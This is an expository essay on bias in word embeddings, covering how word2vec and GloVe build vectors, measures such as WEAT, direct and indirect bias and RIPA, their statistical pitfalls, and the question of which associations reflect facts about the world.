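# Which Biases in Word Embeddings Warrant Intervention, and Why

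## Word embeddings and the meanings of "bias"

A word embedding is a list of numbers, called a vector, that represents a word. The term also refers to the whole collection of vectors for a vocabulary. A program computes each vector from the contexts in which the word appears across a large body of text, so words with similar contexts get similar vectors. Programs for search, translation and résumé sorting use embeddings because they can tell that two words are related with a little arithmetic on the vectors. The vectors reflect the text's associations as well as its grammar and topics. An association is the degree to which two words, or two groups of words, lie close together in an embedding, and the term applies whether or not anything is wrong with that closeness.

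In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) ranked occupations in an embedding of Google News articles along the line from "he" to "she". Nurse came second at the "she" end, after homemaker and just ahead of receptionist, and captain was among the extremes at the "he" end. One can call the association of nurse with woman a fact, since most nurses in the United States are women. One can equally call it a stereotype, since the same embedding completes "father is to doctor as mother is to" with "nurse", and a hospital that hired on that principle would treat people unfairly. The association is also a useful clue for a program that has to work out whom "she" refers to, because it is right more often than not when the sentence offers nothing better. But it can mislead the program too. Rudolph, Shech and Tamir, in *Bias, Machine Learning,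 and Conceptual Engineering*, cite findings that ChatGPT, given a sentence with a nurse and a doctor, tends to attach "she" to the nurse even where that reading makes no sense.

The same association can be accurate, unfair and helpful, depending on what we compare it with and how a program uses it. The way the vectors are made explains why the association exists.

### How text becomes vectors

Word2vec, a 2013 tool from Google, gets its vectors from a prediction task. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) describes two versions. The "continuous bag-of-words" version averages the vectors of the words around a gap (four on each side worked best) and predicts the missing word. The "skip-gram" version takes one word and predicts its neighbours.

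Skip-gram gives every word two vectors, v for its role as the central word and v′ for its role as a neighbour. The probability that word c turns up near word w is then

p(c | w) = exp(v′(c) · v(w)) / Σ exp(v′(x) · v(w)),

where the dot stands for multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results, and the sum runs over every word x in the vocabulary. Training nudges the vectors so as to raise the probability of the neighbours that really occur. The sum is the expensive part, since a vocabulary can hold millions of words. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, got round it with "negative sampling". For each real pair, say nurse and hospital, the program draws a handful of random words (two to five are enough with a large body of text) and adjusts the vectors so that the dot product goes up for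 the real pair and down for the random ones. Nobody supplies a definition of any word.

Two words that appear in the same contexts have to yield the same predictions, so training moves their vectors together even if the words never appear in the same sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that "male nurse" is several times more frequent in text than "female nurse", because writers tend to leave common assumptions unsaid. A program that only counted such phrases would classify "nurse" as masculine. The embedding still places "nurse" closer to "female" because it reflects the wider pattern of contexts.

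GloVe, short for Global Vectors, starts from counts instead of predictions. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, first tabulated how often each word occurs within a short distance of each other word, and then asked which feature of those counts carries meaning. Their example is ice and steam. In a corpus of six billion words, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to appear near ice as near steam, and "gas" only 0.085 times as likely. For "water", which goes with both, the ratio was 1.36, and for "fashion", which goes with neither, 0.96. The raw probabilities do not separate the telling words from the others nearly so well as the ratios do. GloVe therefore looks for vectors that satisfy, as nearly as possible,

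w(i) · u(k) + b(i) + b(k) = log X(i, k),

where X(i, k) is the number of times word k occurs near word i, w(i) is the vector of the word, u(k) is the vector of the context word, and the two b's are constants that soak up how common each word is. The fit gives more weight to frequent pairs than to rare ones, up to a cap. (Engineers call the constants "bias terms". That use of the word has no connection with the rest of the subject.)

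### Closeness and direction

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

Here ‖u‖ is the length of u. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Many researchers first rescale every vector to length 1, which makes the cosine equal to the dot product.

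Real embeddings commonly have around 300 numbers per word, too many to follow by hand. A toy vocabulary with three numbers per word, all of them invented and every vector of length 1, shows the arithmetic:

| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| she | (0.8, 0, 0.6) |
| he | (−0.8, 0, 0.6) |
| nurse | (0.48, 0.64, 0.6) |
| receptionist | (0.36, 0.48, 0.8) |
| captain | (−0.48, −0.64, 0.6) |

For nurse and she the cosine is 0.48 × 0.8 + 0.64 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.744. For nurse and he it is 0.48 × (−0.8) + 0.64 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.6 = −0.024. The third number adds 0.36 to both results; one can think of it as what words for people have in common. The whole gap between the two cosines comes from the first number, the only one on which she and he differ. The second number is something that nurse and receptionist share and that sets them apart from captain, and she and he are both neutral on it. (In a real embedding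 no single number need have so tidy a reading.)

Bolukbasi and colleagues treat a word's unequal distances from "woman" and "man" as a sign of possible bias. Closeness to one of them proves little, they say, because a word like "nurse" lies close to "woman" but also fairly close to "man," since all three refer to humans. Words such as "brother" are an exception, because their meaning should place them nearer to one gender. This is a definitional association, like the one between "queen" and "female."

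Subtracting one word's vector from another's reveals a second kind of structure. In the toy vocabulary, she minus he is (1.6, 0, 0), because everything the two words share cancels and only the difference in gender remains. The line along which such pairs differ is called the gender direction, and researchers use it to measure the gender association of other words. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, found that differences of this sort recur from pair to pair. For example, subtracting man from king and adding woman gives a vector very close to queen.

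GloVe's equation goes some way towards explaining this. Subtract the equation for woman from the equation for man, let the constants take care of overall frequency, and what remains is

(w(man) − w(woman)) · u(k) = log [P(k | man) / P(k | woman)],

where P(k | man) is the probability of finding word k near man. The difference between the two vectors thus encodes the ratio by which each context word prefers one to the other. If "beard" or "pregnant" favours king over queen by about the same factor as it favours man over woman, and likewise for the other context words, then the two differences have to be about equal, and man is to king as woman is to queen.

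In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) propose that the ratios agree because a word behaves like a bundle of attributes, such as feminine or masculine and royal or not royal, each of which independently affects which words appear near it. These independent effects multiply, and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so switching one attribute shifts the vector by a fixed amount whatever the other attributes are. In their idealized model the analogies hold exactly. The model also explains why the analogies survive when the co-occurrences of king with queen and man with woman are deleted from the data. If the association between nurse and woman is likewise spread across their co-occurrences with many other words, deleting the sentences that mention both would probably not remove it.

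A striking analogy is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. Analogies hold less exactly in practice than in theory, and the best GloVe vectors correctly answered 75% of a standard set of 19,544 analogy questions. Researchers also usually exclude the question's own words from the possible answers, so "man is to doctor as woman is to what?" cannot return "doctor", even if that vector is the closest.

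### Embeddings in 2026

Word2vec and GloVe are static, meaning that each word has one vector regardless of the sentence. They are old but still used. Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *A New Pair of GloVes*, trained new GloVe vectors on more recent text and say such vectors remain valuable because they suit settings with few resources, require little computation, and are interpretable. The new vectors also let researchers study the treatment of more groups of people, because they cover words missing from the comparable 2014 set, such as "nonbinary", "latinx" and "transwoman". Kocadag, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings*, likewise note that many language-processing tasks still rely on static vectors, which require less computation than the alternatives.

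According to Talat and Blodgett (2025), in *Ethics and Bias in Natural Language Processing*, large language models increasingly underpin language technology. These models give a word different vectors in different contexts, so "club" gets one vector in a sentence about golf and another in a sentence about sandwiches. Text-embedding models give a whole sentence or document a single vector. A search engine can then compare a query with millions of pages by cosine similarity, and a recruiter's software can compare a job advertisement with résumés. Much of the research on bias in embeddings began with static vectors, which give each word one vector regardless of context. Its results carry over only in part to the newer kinds, although Korchinski and colleagues note that large language models show similar linear structure in their internal representations.

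### What "bias" can mean

In machine learning, bias often means prior information, which is whatever a learner brings to a new case from earlier ones. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) describes bias in this sense as a prerequisite for intelligent action. Its first draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), said more bluntly that "bias is the regularities discovered". By this definition, an embedding without bias would have no content.

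Some philosophers hold a similar view. Louise Antony argues that evidence alone never settles what to conclude, so people need biases to reach conclusions, and Gabbrielle Johnson bases her account of social bias on this idea. Rudolph and colleagues object that Johnson's account counts good science as biased. Someone who sees one sample of bismuth melt at 271 degrees may properly infer that all bismuth does, but should not draw the same kind of inference from one sample of wax, because "wax" is a name for many different mixtures. This reasoning is sound, yet as Rudolph and colleagues read Johnson's account, the person is biased for or against wax. The objection is strong for anyone deciding what to correct in an embedding, because if "bias" covers everything the vectors encode, the term cannot distinguish the part that needs attention.

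Statisticians use "bias" more narrowly, calling an estimate biased if its expected value differs from the true value, so that it errs systematically in one direction. Estimating the share of men in nursing by comparing counts of "male nurse" and "female nurse" would be biased in this sense, and using more text would not remove the bias.

In everyday speech, and in most complaints about technology, bias means a departure from a moral norm. In a hypothetical case from Bolukbasi and colleagues, someone uses a search engine to find a computer science student in a university's directory. The students' pages are nearly identical, but the embedding places computing terms closer to male names than to female ones, so the search engine ranks John's page above Mary's. This is unfair to Mary even if the statistics linking names and professions are accurate.

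In *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), the philosopher Thomas Kelly describes bias in a way that covers both its statistical and moral senses. Bias, in the slogan that Rudolph and colleagues quote, involves "a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness". "Systematic" rules out occasional mistakes, and "genuine" rules out norms that are mere convention. According to the review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Kelly allows for an innocent use of the word as well as a critical one. Calling a coin biased means that it departs from the standard set by a fair coin and implies no blame, whereas calling a referee biased is a criticism for departing from a norm of impartiality. The account excludes bias in the sense of prior information, because merely having expectations does not depart from any norm.

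On Kelly's account, whether the association between "nurse" and "woman" is biased depends on the norm applied. The association may meet a norm of accuracy, provided that its strength tracks the real share of women in the job. A hiring tool that marks down male applicants for nursing posts violates a norm of equal consideration, even if the association is accurate. No one can say whether an embedding is biased without naming the norm, a step that research on language technology has often skipped. Talat and Blodgett call bias an "essentially contested" construct, one with several and sometimes conflicting theoretical understandings, and report that work in the field often under-specifies its own understanding. Rudolph and colleagues make a related complaint about the word "debiasing", which suggests that an engineer could aim for a neutral state independent of any norm. It is safer to use the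 word only for altering an embedding, or its training, to weaken chosen associations.

### Descriptive, prejudicial and task-relevant associations

Naming the norm also helps to sort the associations. A descriptive association matches a measurable fact about the world, such as the share of women in an occupation. A prejudicial association demeans a social group or leads to unfair treatment of its members. A task-relevant association is one that an application needs to work correctly.

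The scheme goes back to Caliskan and colleagues, who looked for known human biases in GloVe vectors using the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which compares how close sets of words lie to one another. They distinguished three kinds of bias: morally neutral ones, such as rating flowers as more pleasant than insects; problematic ones, such as those towards race or gender; and "simply veridical" ones, which reflect how men and women are actually distributed over careers or first names. Their veridical biases are the descriptive associations, and their problematic ones are roughly the prejudicial associations. Their list has no counterpart to task relevance, because relevance depends on the application and they were studying the vectors. For example, the pleasantness of flowers is useful to a program that judges the tone of a review but irrelevant to one that sorts botanical records.

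The categories overlap because each has a different criterion, and a single association, such as the one between "nurse" and "woman", can meet all three. Associations between gender and work also fall on both sides of the original distinction. Caliskan and colleagues count the link between gender and occupation as veridical where it follows employment statistics, but they also report, as a replicated stereotype, that female names are closer to family words and male names to career words.

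One also cannot tell the category from the vectors. In the toy vocabulary, the cosine of nurse with she would be 0.744 whether the association was harmless or ruined someone's job prospects. In their draft, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues argued from this that prejudice is a special case of bias that one can identify only by its negative consequences. They concluded that it is impossible to eliminate prejudice "purely algorithmically", because doing so takes knowledge of a particular society and its ethical problems. The published article instead calls the harmful associations "stereotyped" and reserves "prejudiced" for actions based on them, which already suggests the possibility of leaving the association in place and controlling what a system does with it.

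## How associations in embeddings are measured

Before judging an association, one has to establish that it exists and how strong it is. The best-known test for associations in embeddings uses a design from experimental psychology.

### From reaction times to cosines

In the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998, a participant sorts words into categories by pressing one of two keys. In one round, flower names share a key with pleasant words, and insect names share the other key with unpleasant words. Another round reverses the pairing. Most people sort faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words, and psychologists take the difference in response times as a measure of how closely people associate flowers with pleasantness. Because the test doesn't rely on self-reports, it can detect associations that people would not report or may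 not be aware of.

Caliskan and colleagues built WEAT by putting cosine similarity in the place of reaction time. The test needs four lists of words. Two are target sets of equal size, X and Y, such as 25 flowers and 25 insects. The other two are attribute sets, A and B, such as 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words. Each target word w first gets an association score, its average similarity to the words in A minus its average similarity to the words in B:

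s(w, A, B) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b).

In the toy vocabulary, if A contains only "she" and B contains only "he", nurse scores 0.744 − (−0.024) = 0.768, receptionist scores 0.576, and captain scores −0.768.

The test statistic adds up the scores in each target set and takes the difference:

S = Σ s(x, A, B) − Σ s(y, A, B),

where x runs over X and y over Y. A large S means that the X words lean towards A more than the Y words do. To see whether a value that large could easily arise by accident, a permutation test pools all the target words, splits them into two equal sets in every possible way, and recalculates S for each split. (Two sets of eight words allow 12,870 splits. For longer lists a program has to make do with a sample.) The p-value is the share of splits that give a larger S than the real one. If it is tiny, then dividing the words into flowers and insects fits the geometry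 far better than an arbitrary division would.

Finally, the effect size d expresses the gap between the two sets in units of spread:

d = [mean s(x, A, B) − mean s(y, A, B)] / std,

where std is the standard deviation of the scores of all the target words together.

Caliskan and colleagues first tried the test on associations that nobody objects to. In GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words of web text, flowers were closer than insects to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50 and a p-value below one in ten million. Musical instruments were closer than weapons to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.53. People show the same preferences on the IAT. Because the right answers are already known, a test that got them wrong could not be trusted on race or gender. Getting them right is weaker evidence for the test, because the difference between flowers and insects is easy to detect.

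The corresponding effect sizes for people were 1.35 for flowers and insects and 1.66 for instruments and weapons, in experiments with 32 participants. Caliskan and colleagues warn against comparing these with WEAT effect sizes, because the "subjects" in WEAT are words. A larger effect size in WEAT therefore does not show that the association is stronger in the embedding than in people. Unlike an IAT p-value, which concerns whether a result would hold up with other people, a WEAT p-value concerns how a fixed list of words divides.

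WEAT's effect size, d, is also on a different scale, because its standard deviation includes the gap between the two target sets. This prevents d from exceeding 2. If every flower had one score and every insect another, d would be exactly 2, whether the scores were 0.5 apart or 0.005. The usual labels for effect sizes (0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large) don't apply to WEAT because they come from experiments in which the standard deviation has a different meaning.

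### The gender direction

WEAT needs new word lists for every question, whereas one gender direction can be used for any word. In the toy vocabulary, subtracting "he" from "she" gives this direction exactly. In real embeddings, the difference between two paired words also reflects things other than gender. "Man" is also an exclamation and a verb, "grandfather" can be a verb where "grandmother" can't, and chance variation in word counts shifts every vector a little. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore combined ten pairs: she and he, her and his, woman and man, Mary and John, herself and himself, daughter and son, mother and father, gal and guy, girl and boy, and female and male.

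Each pair yields a difference vector. Principal component analysis then finds the direction along which the ten difference vectors vary most. In the Google News embedding, this direction accounted for far more of the variation than any other, whereas with ten random vectors the share declines gradually from one direction to the next. Bolukbasi and colleagues write g for the vector of length 1 that points along the top direction.

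The researchers also checked the pairs against human judgment. Crowd workers supplied words that are gendered by definition, such as "waitress", and words that carry a gender stereotype, such as "sewing". The researchers classified each word as female if it lay closer to "she" than to "he", and as male otherwise. These classifications matched the workers' views for 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotypical ones. The pair picks up both kinds of association about equally well, so a word's position between "she" and "he" does not show whether its association is definitional or stereotypical.

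### Direct bias and its scale

For a set N of words that ought to be neutral, Bolukbasi and colleagues define the direct bias of an embedding as

DirectBias = (1/|N|) Σ |cos(w, g)|^c,

where |N| is the number of words in the set, the sum runs over those words, and c sets how strict the measure is. With c = 1, the formula gives the average size of the words' gender components. The toy vocabulary's gender direction is (1, 0, 0), so each word's cosine with it is simply its first number, and the direct bias over nurse, receptionist and captain is (0.48 + 0.36 + 0.48)/3 = 0.44. The absolute values keep nurse and captain from cancelling out. With c = 0, any word with a gender component at all counts as 1, however small the component. That suits a system that ranks applicants, where even a slight preference by gender would be unacceptable.

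Direct bias with c = 1 was 0.08 across 327 occupations in the Google News embedding. Bolukbasi and colleagues took this to confirm that many occupation words have a substantial gender component, but the number is hard to interpret on its own. Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues (2019), in *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, trained embeddings of different sizes on the same Wikipedia articles and found that direct bias shrank towards zero as the number of dimensions grew. They attribute this to cosine similarity, since the similarity between randomly chosen words also shrank.

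A little geometry shows how much the dimension matters. A vector that points in a random direction has an average absolute cosine of 0.5 with any fixed line in three dimensions, but only about 0.05 in 300. The toy vocabulary's 0.44 is therefore less than chance would produce, and the 0.08 of Google News is a bit less than twice what chance would produce. (Word vectors do not spread evenly in all directions, so these are only rough yardsticks.)

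The number of dimensions affected the score more than the choice of text did, and in some cases it changed whether Twitter or Wikipedia scored as more biased. Mirzaev and colleagues found that the ranking of professions within an embedding was much steadier, at least from 128 dimensions up. So it is safer to say that "nurse" is more female-associated than "librarian" in a given embedding than to quote a total score for the embedding. Comparisons between texts should also account for the choice of words. When the researchers resampled their word lists, an apparent difference between Reddit's politics and pictures forums was well within the noise, while one between its programming and politics forums remained.

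### Indirect bias

A gender association can also link two words that don't refer to gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues ranked occupations along the line from "softball" to "football". The top occupations at the softball end were, in order, pitcher, bookkeeper, receptionist, registered nurse and waitress. Footballer and businessman ranked highest at the football end. Being a receptionist or a businessman has nothing to do with either sport, so gender is a plausible link. Deleting "she", "he" and every other gendered word from the vocabulary would not change these distances.

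To estimate how much of a similarity comes from gender, they split each vector w into a part along the gender direction, w(g) = (w · g)g, and the remainder, w(⊥) = w − w(g). They then calculate

β(w, v) = [w · v − (w(⊥) · v(⊥)) / (‖w(⊥)‖ ‖v(⊥)‖)] / (w · v).

The fraction inside the brackets is the cosine of the two words after removing their gender components, so β is the proportion by which this removal changes their similarity. β was 67% for softball and receptionist, 35% for softball and waitress, and 29% for softball and registered nurse. It was −1% for softball and pitcher, as one would hope, because pitchers play softball. Gender accounted for 31% of the similarity between football and businessman, but only 2% of that between football and footballer.

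The measure can be close to zero even when both words are strongly associated with gender. In the toy vocabulary, nurse and receptionist both lean towards "she", but their cosine is about 0.96 with or without the gender part, because they are alike in other respects. For nurse and captain, removing the gender part moves the cosine from −0.28 to −0.06, so gender accounts for 77% of their dissimilarity. Bolukbasi and colleagues give mathematician and geometry as a real example of two male-associated words that are close for good reason.

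Both measures depend on the gender direction. In *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023) report the objection that a word's position along this direction is only one form that bias can take. For example, "math" and "delicate" might each be equally close to "she" and "he", but "math" could still be near "scientific" and "delicate" near "caring". A measure that uses only the gender direction would not detect this bias.

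### Why analogies are poor evidence

"Man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker" did more than any formula to make bias in embeddings famous. To solve such a puzzle, the usual program looks for the word d with the highest value of

cos(d, woman) − cos(d, man) + cos(d, computer programmer),

and skips the three words in the question. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, lifted this ban and put the famous questions to the Google News embedding again. With the ban, he is to doctor as she is to nurse. Without it, she is to doctor. The answer for the computer programmer likewise changed from "homemaker" to "computer programmer".

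This does not show that the embedding is free of stereotypes. Without the ban on returning words from the question, accuracy on a standard set of factual analogies fell from 74% to 21%, mostly because the program kept repeating one of those words, as in "man is to king as woman is to king". Given "man is to doctor as woman is to", such a program would return "doctor" whether or not the vectors contained a stereotype. With the ban, it cannot return "doctor" at all, so neither version is a very useful test.

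Bolukbasi and colleagues also used a method that depends less on which questions researchers choose. Given only "she" and "he", their program searches for pairs of words that are at most a distance of 1 apart and whose difference is parallel to the difference between "she" and "he". Ten crowd workers judged each of the 150 best pairs. At least five workers considered 29 of the pairs stereotypical, and at least five considered 72 of them, such as queen and king, appropriate. These proportions are more informative than a handful of striking examples. However, this method also cannot return the egalitarian answer, such as doctor and doctor, because identical words have no difference to compare.

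The settings also affect the answer. For "man is to doctor as woman is to what?", Nissim and colleagues got "midwife" with the original threshold and a vocabulary of the 50,000 most common words. They got "nurse" with 10,000 words and "gynecologist" with 100,000. "Gynecologist" is the 51,839th most common word, so the original cutoff narrowly excluded it. It is unclear whether that answer is a stereotype, since a gynecologist is a doctor whose patients are women.

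People then choose which answers to publish. Nissim and colleagues recount how Thomas Manzini and colleagues, looking for racial stereotypes, accidentally entered a question the wrong way round. They found the analogy "Caucasian is to criminal as black is to police" but reported the reverse as evidence of prejudice against Black people. They corrected the mistake in later versions of their paper. Nissim and colleagues accept that embeddings contain human biases, but argue that someone who looks for an offensive analogy will probably find one.

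### Does WEAT overestimate?

WEAT avoids these problems because it compares whole lists of words, but the lists create other problems. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) offers a two-part proof that the test systematically overestimates bias.

The effect size d is always 2 or −2 when each target set contains a single word. In the toy vocabulary, nurse and captain have association scores of 0.768 and −0.768. The gap between them is 1.536 and the standard deviation is 0.768, so d is 2. But nurse and receptionist, at 0.768 and 0.576, also give a d of 2, because the gap of 0.192 is again twice the standard deviation.

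Ethayarajh and colleagues obtained absurd results from a real embedding by changing the attribute words. "Door" was more male-associated than "curtain" when the attributes were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female-associated when they were "man" and "woman". Both results had an effect size of 2 and a p-value of zero. The p-value means little here, because two words can be split in only two ways and neither split gives a larger statistic than the observed one.

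Published tests use longer lists (Caliskan and colleagues used 6 to 32 words in each target set), and with those d need not be extreme. But the example shows that an effect size reflects how cleanly two sets of words separate and gives little information about how far apart they are.

The other part of the proof concerns word frequency. More common words tend to have longer vectors. Suppose that "door" is neutral, meaning its dot products with "male" and "female" are equal. The cosine divides each dot product by the length of the attribute's vector, so if one attribute is more common than the other, the two cosines differ and WEAT registers an association that the text does not contain. The proof assumes that the vectors reproduce the text's statistics perfectly, which real ones do not. Unequal frequencies could also hide a real association, so "overestimates" is too strong as a general claim,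 although false positives are possible.

Their alternative is the relational inner product association, or RIPA. One finds a vector b of length 1 from the differences between pairs such as man and woman, much as Bolukbasi and colleagues did, and takes the dot product of b with a word's vector w:

RIPA(w) = w · b.

The difference from the earlier measure is that w keeps its original length. If a single pair, x and y, defines b, and the vectors fit the text perfectly, RIPA is proportional to

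log [p(w | x) / p(w | y)],

the logarithm of how much more likely w is to appear near x than near y. This lets a researcher calculate what a word's association should be, given the text, and compare it with what it is in the embedding.

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared gender associations in Wikipedia text with those in skip-gram vectors trained on it. For 200 randomly chosen words without an obvious link to gender, the average strength of the association was nearly the same in the text (0.125) and the embedding (0.119). For 68 words from stereotyped analogies, it rose from 0.253 in the text to 0.450 in the embedding. The female association of "nurse" rose from 0.190 to 1.047. They attribute the increase to the way shared contexts draw vectors together. The average increase was even larger for words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen". At least for skip-gram, then, a score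 taken from the vectors can exaggerate a gender association already in the text, whether it comes from a stereotype or from the word's meaning.

### How certain is a score?

RIPA has no significance test, and Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that WEAT should not have one either. Whether an association is due to chance depends on how often the words occur together in the text, and the vectors alone do not contain that information. *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (Vallebueno and Manning, 2024) introduces GloVe-V, which recovers some of this information by using the co-occurrence data to estimate a variance for each GloVe vector. A researcher who finds that one group of names is closer than another to some set of words can then test whether the difference exceeds the noise from sparse data.

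The choice of words also adds uncertainty. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak note that word lists in this literature often have only 5 to 50 entries, and that WEAT averages each target word's similarities before it does any statistics. The averages hide how much the individual similarities vary. The permutation test does not account for this variation, because it reshuffles only the target words, not the attribute words.

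To show the effect, they simulated an embedding without bias, drawing the distances between 16 target words and 16 attribute words at random around a common mean. They picked a rather unusual sample with an effect size of 1.27, which is very large by the usual labels. Yet the gap in raw distance between the two target sets was tiny. On a scale from 0 to 2, its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.005 to 0.061 for one attribute set and included zero for the other. They also report that about 38% of their bias-free samples gave an effect size at least as extreme. This is hard to reconcile with the model they describe, in which independent draws should produce such a value about once in a hundred samples. Their argument about scale does not depend on the 38%, because an effect size above 1 can still accompany a difference in distance that hardly anyone would care about.

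They propose a Bayesian model that treats each individual distance as a data point and estimates the association for each target word and for the whole list. They also add control words, some neutral and some that describe people without any stereotype, because words about people may lie close to a group's name for reasons unrelated to stereotypes. Applied to lists on religion, gender and race, the model gave wide ranges of plausible values and mostly small differences from the controls. They conclude that lists this short usually provide no strong reason to claim a systematic bias. This is mainly an argument for longer lists and for controls, and it doesn't show that there is no bias.

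### Common words and rare words

Ethayarajh and colleagues thought that unequal frequencies would seldom matter for gender, because "man" and "woman" or "boy" and "girl" are about equally common. But in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) counted 11.8 million occurrences of "he" in the English Wikipedia and only 3.5 million of "she". They measured the gender association of about 222,000 words with the kind of score WEAT uses. Very common words scored as male-associated on average with both skip-gram and GloVe, and rare words scored as female-associated with GloVe.

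Common words might score as more male because they really do appear more often near male words in Wikipedia. To test this, Valentini and colleagues shuffled all the words of the corpus into random order five times and trained new embeddings on the results. Shuffling preserves each word's frequency but removes its context, so no word can have a real association with any other. The pattern persisted, with large effects for common words, so at least part of a gender score can come from word frequency alone.

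They recommend a measure that skips the vectors and uses counts:

log [P(x | A) / P(x | B)],

that is, how much more likely word x is to appear near the words in A than near those in B. It showed no clear dependence on frequency, only a slight lean towards male at all frequencies. It is also the quantity to which RIPA is proportional in the ideal case. The price is that counts register only words that actually appear together, so phrases like "male nurse" can mislead them. One has to choose between a measure that frequency distorts and one that misses what writers leave unsaid, or report both.

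The distortion can mislead a whole study. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) used 1.12 billion tweets to adapt an embedding to each of 214 American metropolitan areas. They ran WEAT on each, with Black and white names as targets and pleasant and unpleasant words as attributes. The scores had a correlation of 0.23 with both residents' average bias on the IAT and the bias they openly reported. Both correlations held after controlling for poverty, education, population and region, which seemed to support the method.

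WEAT scores were lower in areas with more racial resentment and more residential segregation, the opposite of what one would expect. When van Loon and colleagues controlled for how often Black names appeared in an area's tweets relative to white ones, the two correlations fell to 0.06 and 0.10, and no measure of racial attitudes was still significantly associated with the scores. Their explanation is that people use positive words more often than negative ones, and embeddings tend to put rare words near other rare words. Black names are rare in tweets from areas where few Black people live, so they end up closer to the unpleasant words, regardless of residents' racial attitudes. Studies that compare places or periods therefore need to check name frequency first, though the result does not make every WEAT finding on race an artifact.

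### Newer embeddings and other groups

Cosine similarity works best when vectors are spread about evenly in all directions, but in many newer models they crowd into a narrow cone. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, report an average cosine of 0.997 between randomly sampled pairs of vectors from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, compared with 0.192 for GloVe. If crowding raised every cosine equally, WEAT's subtraction would cancel the increase, but an increase that differed between the word lists could inflate a real association or conceal it.

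Whitening corrects lopsided embeddings by shifting the vectors so that their average is zero and then rescaling the space until they vary equally in every direction. In one study of seven models, whitening changed more than 30% of the 70 results on the ten standard WEAT tests from significant to not significant or the other way round, and it moved effect sizes in both directions. It also improved the most lopsided models' scores on word similarity benchmarks. This is some reason to prefer the WEAT results obtained with whitening, but not a decisive one, because there is no independent measure of an embedding's bias against which to check either set.

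Measures for race are less developed than those for gender, partly because no pair of words distinguishes race as clearly as "she" and "he" distinguish gender. *Anchoring race* (2026) compares ways of constructing a race direction in embeddings of South African news, Google News and Wikipedia. A direction built from sub-Saharan African and European names was more stable across the three embeddings than the alternatives and agreed best with human ratings. American names, the standard choice in WEAT, transferred less well, so a list that works for one country's text cannot simply be reused for another's. Researchers have proposed several measures for people who belong to more than one group, such as Black women, but Kocadag and colleagues find no commonly agreed measure for static embeddings.

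Chuthamsatid, Potka and Thomo, in *Word Embedding Bias in Large Language Models*, apply a version of WEAT with a single target set to embeddings from OpenAI and Google, and analyze words of different frequencies separately. *RPAM* (2026) adapts WEAT to models that generate text by replacing the cosine with the probability that a model continues a prompt about the target with an attribute word. It calculates the effect size as WEAT does.

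### What no measure can show

Better word lists and corrections for frequency can make a score describe the embedding more accurately, but they cannot determine what the score means for people. Caliskan and colleagues found that flowers were more strongly associated with pleasantness than insects were, with an effect size of 1.50. One of their tests gave the same effect size for European American names compared with African American names. Many people would want to correct the association involving names, but few would want to correct the one involving flowers and insects.

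No score can show whether an association is true, harmful or needed. Someone has to make part of that judgment before calculating direct bias, by choosing which words belong in N, the set of words treated as gender-neutral. "Nurse" belongs in N if the program will rank job applicants, but not if a historian will use the embedding to trace how newspapers wrote about women's work.

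## Associations that match facts about the world

Governments count how many men and women work in each occupation and how many have each first name. Researchers can therefore check some of an embedding's associations against figures that don't depend on the text it was trained on.

A descriptive association matches a measurable fact about the world, so an exact definition has to specify the fact. Suppose we have a list of words, such as job titles, and a measured quantity p(w) for each word w, such as the percentage of women in the job. The association between the jobs and gender is descriptive of p to the extent that the words' gender scores track p. At the least, a job that mostly women do should score on the female side. A stricter standard is that the scores rank the jobs correctly by p, and the strictest is that we can calculate the right percentage from each score. The definition also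 has to specify a place and a date, because the share of women among American surgeons in 2015 is a different fact from their share in 1950, or in Britain.

### Accurate about what?

An embedding can accurately reflect its training texts and still misrepresent what those texts describe. In *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018) trained vectors on New York Times articles from 1988 to 2005. Throughout the period, words related to Islam, such as "mosque", were more closely associated with words like "terror", "bomb" and "violence" than words related to Christianity were. The association grew after the World Trade Center bombing of 1993 and again after September 11, 2001. It reflects what the newspaper printed, but it can't be used to estimate how often Muslims commit violence, because newspapers report attacks and not ordinary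 days at a mosque.

Embeddings trained on specialist text can also contain inaccurate associations. In *Gender bias in (non)-contextual clinical word embeddings for stereotypical medical categories*, Sogancioglu, Mijsters and colleagues (2022) found that two clinical embeddings associate some diseases with gender in ways that conflict with the medical literature.

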